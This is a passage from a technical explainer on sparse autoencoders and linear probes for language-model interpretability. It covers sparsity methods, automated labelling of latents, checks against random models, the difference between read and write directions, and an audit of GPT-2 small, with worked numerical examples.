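Two of the five latents fire. The decoder adds 1.9 times the food column to 0.9 times the red column, which gives *ĥ* = (1.14, 1.52, 0.9). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.1² = 0.02.

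The tool latent has a small positive dot product because its column is not perpendicular to those of food and red. Superposition causes this interference, and here the constant of −0.1 removes it. The constant also lowers the other two strengths from their true values of 2 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.9. If *λ* is 0.2, the true strengths would give a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.60, while the lower strengths give a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.58. Because of the L1 penalty, a slight underestimate therefore gives a lower loss. For a column of length 1 that is perpendicular to the other active columns, the best strength is the true one minus *λ*/2.

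### Why sparsity should favour concepts, and when it need not

An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states accurately without finding concepts. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) point out in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that, without a sparsity rule, an autoencoder could copy the coordinates of the hidden state into some of its latents and leave the rest at zero.

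Suppose that food and red are perpendicular directions, and that a token contains food at strength 1 and no red. One latent along the food direction can represent this token with an L1 sparsity penalty of 1. Two latents that point 45 degrees to either side of food would each need a strength of about 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41. If most tokens contain one concept or the other but rarely both, latents along the concept directions give the lowest penalty overall.

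If a token contains both "red" and "food" at strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 with separate latents but only 1.41 with a single "red food" latent halfway between them. If the two concepts often occur together, an SAE with latents to spare can lower its loss by devoting one to the combination. The loss favors short descriptions of a hidden state, and the shortest may not represent each concept separately.

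Sparsity also can't fully determine which directions an SAE learns when many concepts share a small space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, made artificial 32-dimensional hidden states from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. They trained SAEs on these states from several random starting points. The 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. This is probably because many sets of vectors in a plane can rebuild the same hidden states about equally well, so the set the SAE learns depends on its starting point.

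In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of concepts in text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

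These artificial hidden states have one active direction for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use at most one active latent for every 20 dimensions. Real hidden states may be less crowded than the artificial ones, but a small number of active latents doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many concepts a real hidden state contains. The experiment still shows that an SAE can be sparse and fairly accurate while most of its columns are wrong.

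### Five ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty uses one number to control both which latents fire and how strongly they fire. In the example, any penalty large enough to set the tool latent to zero also shrinks the food and red latents. Newer types of SAE control the two separately.

A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. In the example, with *k* = 2 and no encoder constant, the SAE keeps food at 2 and red at 1 and rebuilds the hidden state exactly. But *k* is the same for every token, regardless of how many concepts the token's hidden state contains. With *k* = 3, the tool latent would also fire, at 0.08, and with *k* = 1, the SAE would drop red.

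BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest strengths across a batch of *n* tokens, wherever they occur. Suppose *k* = 1 and the batch consists of "apple" and "the", and the largest strength for "the" is 0.5. TopK would keep one latent for each token, but BatchTopK keeps food and red for "apple" and nothing for "the", because both are stronger than 0.5. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the batch rule, so that a token's latents don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

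JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting strengths below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, food would stay at 2, red would stay at 1, and tool would be zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength. This number usually stays the same when a threshold moves slightly, so ordinary gradient descent can't use it to adjust the thresholds. McDougall and colleagues therefore train them with an approximate gradient.

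In a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, the first part of the list of latents must rebuild the hidden state on its own, and so must a longer part and the whole list. A short list has no room for narrow concepts, which should push broad ones to the front. The designer combines this loss with one of the other rules for choosing the active latents and setting their strengths. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Matryoshka training helps to reduce feature absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing on some members of its category because a narrower one has taken over. It may also make the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance than their TopK ones, although they also had only a quarter as many latents.

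Gerasimov and colleagues compared four of the five types, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They also retrained the SAEs from different random starting points. In the table, a latent is stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder column whose cosine similarity to its own is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
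|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the least accurate reconstructions but the most repeatable directions. The unstable latents responded mostly to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments. They contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so instability is a smaller problem than the raw counts make it seem. Before reporting a food direction, a researcher can still check whether it reappears in a second run.

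### Published collections

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use published ones. Google's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) loaded SAEs from both collections with SAELens, a software library. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose Gemma 2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for their 2026 study because these collections include SAEs for both models.

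Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents at most layers, and up to a million at four selected depths. Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents and a *k* of 50 or 100. Nalagatla's study of sign patterns includes Gemma 3-4B, which has SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen 3.5-4B, which has none in Qwen-Scope.

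### How a latent gets its name

Training identifies each latent only by a number, so researchers usually start interpreting it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues showed the top 20 texts for each latent they discussed. For latent 31,164,353 of their largest SAE, essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

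The texts that activate a latent most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. When the Golden Gate latent fired weakly, the text was often about other bridges, monuments or tourist attractions. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well the text matched the latent's proposed name for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents. The strongest activations matched very well, and weaker ones less so. It was harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. Both measurements are needed to tell whether a latent represents a category, because a latent might fire only on foods and still miss most of them.

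People can't read the texts that most strongly activate each of a million latents, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues followed a procedure in which GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 of these texts for a latent and writes a short description. A second copy then receives the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

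*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two other tests. "Fuzzing" marks certain tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them. In "simulation", the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real strengths.

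A description's score depends on which texts it is tested on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also scored descriptions on randomly chosen texts, to make sure that good scores did not come only from the strongest activations. However, random texts rarely reveal that a description is too broad. For example, a latent might fire only on "bread" but be described as "food". If 5 of the 50 inactive texts mention other foods, the judge gets only those 5 wrong out of 100 and scores 95%. Using more inactive texts about other foods, such as soup and cheese, would reveal the mistake.

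Descriptions also vary with their writer, so a label from a public website is best treated as a first guess. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a language model to describe latents. On one measure, the model's descriptions scored 58.4, compared with 52.5 for GPT-5's and 33.9 for those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents.

All these methods describe the input that makes a latent fire. To see what the latent might do to the output, a researcher can multiply its decoder column by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into next-token scores. This gives one number for each token, and the column most directly promotes the tokens with the largest numbers. The calculation ignores any later layers, so it is most informative near the end of the model.

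The inputs that activate a latent and the outputs it promotes can suggest different names for it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that strongly promoted plural verbs when they increased its activation. In sentences that begin like "The men that the dog sees", the next verb should agree with "men", but the latent's natural activation depended on whether the noun inside the clause, here "dog", was singular or plural. The model was therefore not using the latent to make the verb agree with "men", even though the latent promoted plural verbs.

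### Finding "the food latent"

To find a direction for food, a researcher can search the latents' descriptions for the word "food", but starting from labelled words is more direct. The researcher runs food and non-food words through the model, passes their hidden states through the encoder, and ranks all the latents by how well their strengths separate the two lists. This search uses labels, so the choice of non-food words matters as much as it does for a probe.

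*Qwen-Scope* left hidden states of extreme length out of the training data, and on two of its models these occurred mostly at the first token of a text. A food word with nothing before it may therefore have a hidden state unlike any the SAE learned to rebuild, so it is safer to place the word later in a sentence.

A common way to rank latents is by the difference between their average strengths on the two lists. This favours latents with large strengths, even if they respond to only a few members. Suppose one latent fires at 30 on two of twelve foods, another fires at 3 on all twelve, and neither fires on other words. Their averages on the foods are 5 and 3, so the first latent ranks higher. The second has a much higher AUC, at 1 compared with 0.58 for the first, if ties count as half.

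Solinsky and Pakhomov ranked latents for singular and plural nouns by Cliff's delta, the chance that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member minus the chance that it scores lower. This equals 2 × AUC − 1, so their cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. They used the ranking only as a first filter, then swapped a latent's strength between matching singular and plural sentences and measured how the model's preference between verb forms changed across 367 pairs. Some latents that marked plural nouns had no effect on this preference.

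The search can also fail to find a latent for a category. In three of their four sets of sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents for plural nouns but none for singular ones. They suggest that the model treats singular as the default and marks only plural. Other default categories may also lack their own latents.

Picking the best of many latents inflates its score. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents, all unrelated to food, and each ranks the words in random order. With five foods and five non-foods, there are 252 ways to choose which five words come first, so about 260 latents would separate the lists perfectly by chance. With twelve of each, a perfect score would be unlikely, but the best latent would still have about an even chance of reaching an AUC of 0.96 or more. On new words, its expected AUC would be 0.5. Real latents are inactive on most words, which makes lucky rankings rarer,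 but the researcher should still choose the latent with one set of words and report its score on another, as when choosing the layer for a probe.

Even a random direction can carry some information about a concept. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2-2B and picked the single best latent for each task, such as recognising sentiment, language or profession. In one BatchTopK setting, a classifier that used only this latent reached an accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. When they fixed the encoder rows at random values and trained the rest, the single-latent classifier still reached 0.65.

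When they fixed the decoder columns at random values instead, accuracy was again 0.70. The test uses only how strongly the latent activates, which the encoder determines. A latent can therefore pass even if its decoder column is random, so detecting food is not by itself evidence that the column is a food direction.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high description score is good evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. If it is, SAEs on untrained models should score badly. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to three random versions: the weights before any training, weights drawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained ones, and the same random weights with the trained embeddings kept. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place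 of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time.

They trained a separate TopK SAE for each model version and layer, with 64 latents per dimension, *k* = 32 and 100 million tokens of text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and was used for the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

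The texts that activate latents most strongly suggest why random models do so well. One latent in an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "trainers" whatever its meaning, in texts about tennis coaches and medical simulators and in an advertisement for Asics shoes. Random layers can preserve enough of a word's embedding for an SAE to pick it out, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe.

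Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents fired on many different words and still scored well. In the random models, most latents stayed tied to one or a few words. This suggests a more demanding test than the description score. For a category such as food, the latent should fire on many different foods, including ones not used to select it. A model with fully random weights would not systematically group "bread" with "soup", but a model that keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the other weights might, because those embeddings already separate many categories.

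Training the SAE again from a different random starting point offers another check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Many latents from the trained model reappeared after retraining, but few from the random copy did, even though the random copy's latents could still have high description scores.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. In their closest comparison, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. But this restriction is mild, because a column can meet it and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, which is far more than chance would give in thousands of dimensions. With fully random encoder rows, only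 about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The description score can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a truly random one, but not from one whose columns have moved only part of the way towards a concept.

Tests against human labels separate a trained SAE from random directions more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared latents with attributes that experts had marked in descriptions of clinical trials. Individual SAE latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for an equal number of random directions and 5 for the individual coordinates of the hidden state.

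## Why can a correct probe and a correct decoder feature point in different directions?

A linear probe and an SAE latent's encoder row both measure a concept in the hidden state. The latent's decoder column is the direction the latent adds to the SAE's reconstruction of that state. These read and write directions generally differ unless the concept's direction is perpendicular to those of the other concepts in the data.

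### Food and colour in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and contain only two concepts. Food adds *f* = (1, 0) to the hidden state and colour adds *c* = (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state is then (1, 0) for "bread", (0.6, 0.8) for "red", (1.6, 0.8) for "red apple" and (0, 0) for "the".

Projecting onto *f* is an unreliable way to measure food, because *f* is not perpendicular to the colour direction. The projection is 1 for "bread", but it is also 0.6 for "red". A cut-off of 0.8 would still separate these four examples, but if "crimson" contains colour at strength 2, it scores 1.2 and is misclassified as a food.

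A vector *r* that reads food and ignores colour has to meet two conditions:

$$r \cdot f = 1, \qquad r \cdot c = 0$$

The first condition makes the first entry of *r* equal to 1. The second then requires 0.6 + 0.8*r*₂ = 0, so *r* = (1, −0.75). This vector gives exactly 1 for "bread" and "red apple" and 0 for "red", "crimson" and "the". Its length is 1.25, so its cosine with *f* is 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though both vectors are correct. Scaled to length 1, *r* becomes (0.8, −0.6). This is also the direction with the widest gap between foods and non-foods, so logistic regression with a weak penalty would approach it.

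The negative weight serves only to subtract the part of the first coordinate that comes from colour. It doesn't mean that foods have low values on the second coordinate. If the first four examples are equally common, that coordinate averages 0.4 for both foods and non-foods.

The two directions can differ even more when the hidden states leave some dimensions unused. If a third coordinate is always zero, the probe (1, −0.75, 5) reads food as accurately as (1, −0.75, 0), but its cosine with the food direction is only 0.19. A penalty on large weights prevents this by favouring the shorter vector.

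Noise pulls the best probe back towards *f*. Suppose that half of the foods and half of the other words have a colour, and that each coordinate has independent noise with variance 0.25. LDA then gives a vector proportional to (0.82, −0.24), whose cosine with *f* is 0.96. Turning the probe further away from colour would remove more interference but also weaken the food signal relative to the noise.

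### What the difference of means recovers

If food and colour occur independently, colour cancels out of the difference of means, leaving exactly *f* = (1, 0). In this case, the difference of means recovers the write direction, while a trained probe finds the read direction.

Now suppose that colour is present in 80% of food cases and 20% of others. The difference of means becomes:

$$f + (0.8 - 0.2)\,c = (1, 0) + 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48)$$

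Its cosine with *f* is 0.94. It is still closer to the food direction than the exact reader is, but it now contains colour.

With very little noise, LDA still finds (0.8, −0.6) in this case, because colour varies within each group and is therefore an unreliable predictor of food. But with the same noise as before, the probe uses colour as evidence of food, and "red" scores 68% as high as "bread", compared with 60% for a plain projection onto *f*. So a correlation in the data can affect both estimators.

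The difference between reading and writing matters most when a researcher adds a probe's vector to a hidden state. In terms of the two concepts, the unit probe vector is:

$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25\,f - 0.75\,c$$

Adding the probe direction raises food by 1.25 and lowers colour by 0.75. "Red apple" loses most of its colour, and "bread", which had none, ends up with a colour strength of −0.75, a value that never occurs in the data. The food probe's output doesn't show this side effect, because the probe is designed to be unaffected by colour. Its output rises by 1.25, compared with 1 when adding *f* itself. Checking the intervention requires measuring colour as well.

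### Encoder rows and decoder columns

The same two concepts show why an SAE's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Let the decoder columns be *f* and *c*. If the encoder rows were also *f* and *c*, "red apple" would activate both latents at 1.6 instead of 1, and the reconstruction would be 60% too long. With encoder rows of (1, −0.75) for food and (0, 1.25) for colour, both latents activate at 1 and the reconstruction is exact. Each of these rows is perpendicular to the other concept's decoder column.

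*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, with an encoder that detects and a decoder that generates. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a latent's encoder and decoder vectors as a pair and notes that one may be interpretable when the other isn't. But the SAE is a separate network from the transformer, so a decoder column is only a hypothesis about what the transformer adds to the residual stream.

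Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, proved that a related method does recover both vectors under certain conditions. They train an autoencoder on the differences between the hidden states of paired texts, where only some concepts change within each pair. If *A* is the matrix whose columns are the directions of the changing concepts, the best solution has a decoder equal to *A* and an encoder equal to its pseudoinverse, apart from the order and scale of the concepts. For food and colour:

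$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of *A* write the two concepts and the rows of its inverse read them.

The proof assumes that concepts combine linearly and that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so at most *d* concepts can change. It also assumes that the pairs are varied enough that no two concepts always change together, and that training reaches the best solution at the correct level of sparsity. Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. When a hidden state can contain more than *d* concepts, an encoder row usually can't be perpendicular to every other concept's direction, because those directions span the whole space. The encoder then depends on a threshold to remove the remaining interference, and on few concepts being active at once.

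### Haufe's result

Neuroimaging researchers met this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The linear model that best recovers the brain signal subtracts the second recording from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Anyone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both sensors record the brain signal.

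They call the weights a filter, and the vector by which the signal appears in the data a pattern. To get from one to the other, let *s* = *w* · *h* be the reader's score, and write the hidden state, measured from its mean, as *h* = *as* + *n*. Here *a* is the pattern and *n* is everything else. If *n* is uncorrelated with *s*, the covariance of *h* with *s* is *a* times the variance of *s*. The same covariance is also Σ_h *w*, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the hidden states, members and non-members together. Therefore:

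$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

Multiplying a linear reader's weights by the covariance of the data thus recovers the pattern, up to scale. For food and colour, if each is present half of the time and they occur independently:

$$\Sigma_h\, r = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

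This points exactly along *f*, and dividing by the variance of the score, 0.25, gives (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear reader has exactly one pattern of this kind. Two conditions determine whether that pattern is the direction the concept adds.

The formula needs a probe that extracts the concept accurately. If *f* is used as the probe, its scores also partly reflect colour, and the formula gives (0.34, 0.12), whose cosine with *f* is only 0.94. A probe that performs badly on new words is therefore a poor starting point.

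The rest of the hidden state must also be uncorrelated with the concept. If colour is present in 80% of food cases and 20% of others, even the exact reader gives (0.34, 0.12), a quarter of the contaminated difference of means. Adding a reader for colour solves this in the example. The formula for several readers multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix of their scores and returns exactly (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), despite the correlation. It requires that no reader's score is a linear combination of the others. But in a language model, a researcher would need accurate readers for every concept correlated with food.

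It is no accident that the formula and the difference of means gave the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write out the reason for language models. If *π* is the share of members, Σ_w the covariance within the groups and Δμ the difference of means, then the total covariance is Σ_h = Σ_w + *π*(1 − *π*)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying this by LDA's weights, Σ_w⁻¹Δμ, gives:

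$$\Sigma_h \Sigma_w^{-1} \Delta\mu = \Delta\mu + \pi(1-\pi)\, k\, \Delta\mu, \qquad k = \Delta\mu \cdot (\Sigma_w^{-1} \Delta\mu)$$

Here *k* is a single number, so the result is the difference of means, up to scale. For LDA, the conversion therefore adds no information beyond the two averages. For regularised or logistic probes, the equality is only approximate, but it can be very close. Across 150 probes on two language models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means.

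The formula is more useful when there are no labels. For example, a researcher could multiply an SAE's encoder row by Σ_h and compare the result with the latent's decoder column. Because ReLU or a threshold changes the encoder's output, the covariance between the hidden state and the latent's actual activation would be more accurate. Correlated latents would still distort the result.

Haufe and colleagues compared weights with true patterns in 100 simulated datasets. Each had 64 sensors, and the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. Logistic regression weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Regularisation raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. Regularisation can therefore bring weights closer to the pattern, but they still need to be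 converted.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in trained image networks. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured the true change in the hidden state by comparing each image with and without the concept. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true change, but a classifier's weights separated the images better.

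### The causal inner product

Haufe's formula converts readers into writers using the covariance of the hidden states. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derived another conversion, which uses the model's output vocabulary. It applies to the final hidden state, *λ*. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of *λ* with that token's output vector, *γ*. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore:

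$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$$

If the differences for "woman" and "man", "actress" and "actor" and other such pairs all point the same way, we can use their common direction to read the concept male–female from *λ*. Unlike a trained probe, this direction doesn't depend on correlations in a set of labelled texts. It also measures which word the model is about to produce, which is slightly different from what a trained probe measures.

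To write male–female, we add a vector to *λ* that changes the odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king". This vector must therefore be perpendicular to the readers of capitalisation and other concepts that can vary independently of male–female. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. For example, English–French is causally separable from male–female but not from English–Russian, because a word can't switch from English to both French and Russian at once.

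A causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product *u* · *v* with *u* · *Mv*, where the matrix *M* makes the readers of all separable concepts perpendicular to each other. If *g* is the reader for male–female, *Mg* is then perpendicular, in the ordinary sense, to the readers of all the other separable concepts. This is what the write direction requires. If there are *d* − 1 of these concepts with linearly independent readers, only one line through the origin meets the requirement, so *M* must turn the reader into the writer. Park and colleagues estimate *M* as the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors:

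$$\text{write direction} = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \times \text{read direction}$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the output vectors vary independently and equally along the readers (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Their covariance matrix is then proportional to the first matrix below, and the conversion gives the food direction again:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

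This depends on each concept having two values and a single direction, and the next word must be enough to tell which value it has. There must also be exactly *d* mutually separable concepts, and their readers must span the *d*-dimensional space. No inner product can make more than *d* vectors perpendicular in *d* dimensions, so the exact result does not hold under superposition of separable concepts. Separable concepts must also be uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. These assumptions still allow a family of matrices, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing the one they used.

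"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports experiments on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. Word pairs shared a direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. After the prompt "Long live the", adding more of the male–female write direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

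*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Multiplying by the inverse covariance has the same effect as rescaling the output vectors to vary equally in every direction before taking their dot products. In thousands of dimensions, most pairs of vectors are then nearly perpendicular. The intervention test has the same problem. Adding a vector to the final hidden state changes the log-odds of two words by that vector's dot product with the difference between their output vectors, so the test largely measures the same inner products. The method may still be a good way to avoid side effects, but the near-zero inner products are weak evidence that it reveals the structure of the concepts.

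It is also unclear how to use the method for a concept like food, because "bread" has no non-food counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". Park and colleagues did not study the middle layers, where researchers usually train probes and SAEs.

### What to compare with what

The cosine between the food reader and the food direction is 0.8 only in the original coordinates. If we multiply the second coordinate of every hidden state by three, *f* stays at (1, 0), *c* becomes (0.6, 2.4), and the reader's second weight shrinks to a third of its value.

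| Second coordinate | Food direction | Exact reader | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 0.80 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 3 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.25) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Divided by 3 | (1, 0) | (1, −2.25) | 0.41 | 1 |

Yao and colleagues show how directions change when an invertible matrix *T* changes every hidden state *h* to *Th*. Vectors that write to the hidden state change from *v* to *Tv*, and vectors that read from it change from *w* to (*T*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. Differences of means and decoder columns change like write vectors, while probe weights and encoder rows change like read vectors. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all cosines between these vectors. Sadeghi and Becker apply the same distinction when they transfer directions between models. They transfer write directions with a linear map from the first model to the second, and read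 directions with the transpose of the map from the second to the first.

Researchers often rescale hidden states before training a probe, for example by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The resulting weights apply to the rescaled hidden states, so researchers have to divide them by the same standard deviations before using them on the original ones. Rescaling can also change the trained probe's scores, because a penalty on large weights affects coordinates differently depending on their size.

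The original coordinates in a transformer's middle layers are not entirely arbitrary. The rescaling step before each block depends on the hidden state's Euclidean length, and stretching the coordinates changes this length while rotating them doesn't. So the cosine between a probe and a decoder feature can be a real property of a particular trained model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but want evidence that the cosine is stable across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion.

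A probe is best compared with an encoder row, since both are read directions, and a difference of means with a decoder column, since both are write directions. Two identical directions of the same kind stay identical however the space is stretched, but a read direction and a write direction that match in one set of coordinates can differ in another. The cosine between two different write directions still depends on the scaling, so a study should report whether it standardised the hidden states.

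A researcher can compare a probe with decoder columns using dot products, which, unlike cosines, don't change when the space is stretched. An exact food reader has a dot product of 1 with the food column and 0 with the colour column in every row of the table. A trained probe's overall scale is arbitrary, so only the ratios between columns matter, and a good food probe should have a much larger dot product with the food column than with columns for colour, animals or tools. The researcher can also multiply the probe by Σ_h and then take its cosine with the decoder column. A low cosine would then mean a real difference between the two estimates of the direction that food adds, although the difference could still come from concepts correlated with food in the probe's word lists.

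## How closely do probe directions and decoder features match in real models?

A decoder column should usually be closer to a difference of means than to a trained probe, because the column writes a concept while a probe reads it. Yet in a July 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 differences of means had a reasonably close match among the decoder columns. Studies that allow a combination of several latents find better agreement.

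### How much similarity would chance produce?

GPT-2 small has hidden states of 768 dimensions, and the SAE in the audit has 24,576 latents. The cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04. A search for the closest decoder column takes the largest of 24,576 such values, which for random vectors is typically about 0.15 and exceeds 0.17 only about one time in 20. Over 83 searches, the best match would be about 0.18.

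Real hidden states are concentrated in some directions, which raises these figures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, note that hidden states cluster around a dominant mean direction. If the concept directions and decoder columns were random vectors within the same 100 dimensions, the highest of 24,576 cosines would typically be about 0.40, and the highest over 83 searches about 0.48. A researcher can measure the real chance level by shuffling the prompt labels and repeating the search. The directions found with shuffled labels contain no concept but are concentrated in the same way as the real ones.

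### The audit of GPT-2 small

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested a public SAE trained on hidden states after the eighth of the model's twelve layers. The test used 83 concepts from geography, science, sport and skilled trades such as beekeeping and glassblowing. For each concept, Bal wrote eight prompts that express it and eight that don't, and took the difference between the two sets' average hidden states at the final token. The closest decoder column counted as a match if its absolute cosine with this difference was at least 0.5.

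Of the seven concepts that passed, one had a matching latent that never fired on the prompts about that concept. That is 14%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 58%.

Bal also tested whether the matching latents affect what the model writes. One test set the latent to zero, put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, and measured the change in the scores of words typical of the concept. Specificity is this change divided by the average change for the other concepts' words, so a value of 1 means the latent affects both equally. The median was 1.6 (95% interval 0.05 to 5.3). When the latent was switched on instead, the median was 2.2 (interval 0.7 to 3.5). Both intervals include 1, so the audit is weak evidence that even the matched latents control their concepts.

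The same latents were also the closest match for several concepts far more often than expected by chance. Latent 14149 was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosines with them included both positive and negative values, with absolute values between 0.30 and 0.70. Two other latents were the closest match for five concepts each, and another for four. If each concept were matched to a latent at random, the chance of any two concepts sharing one would be only about 13%. Since the cosines for latent 14149 go up to 0.70, at least one of the seven matches is with this latent, which cannot be specific to a single concept.

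Bal sees these collisions as evidence that the SAE has too few separate directions for distant concepts, but leaves open whether the collisions come from how the audit estimated its concept directions.

### How well do sixteen prompts fix a direction?

With eight prompts in each group, the difference of means contains a lot of noise. Suppose that the true difference has length *δ* and that each of the 768 coordinates varies independently within each group, with standard deviation *σ*. The noise then has a squared length of about 768 × (*σ*²/8 + *σ*²/8) = 192*σ*², and the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about:

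$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 192\,\sigma^2}}$$

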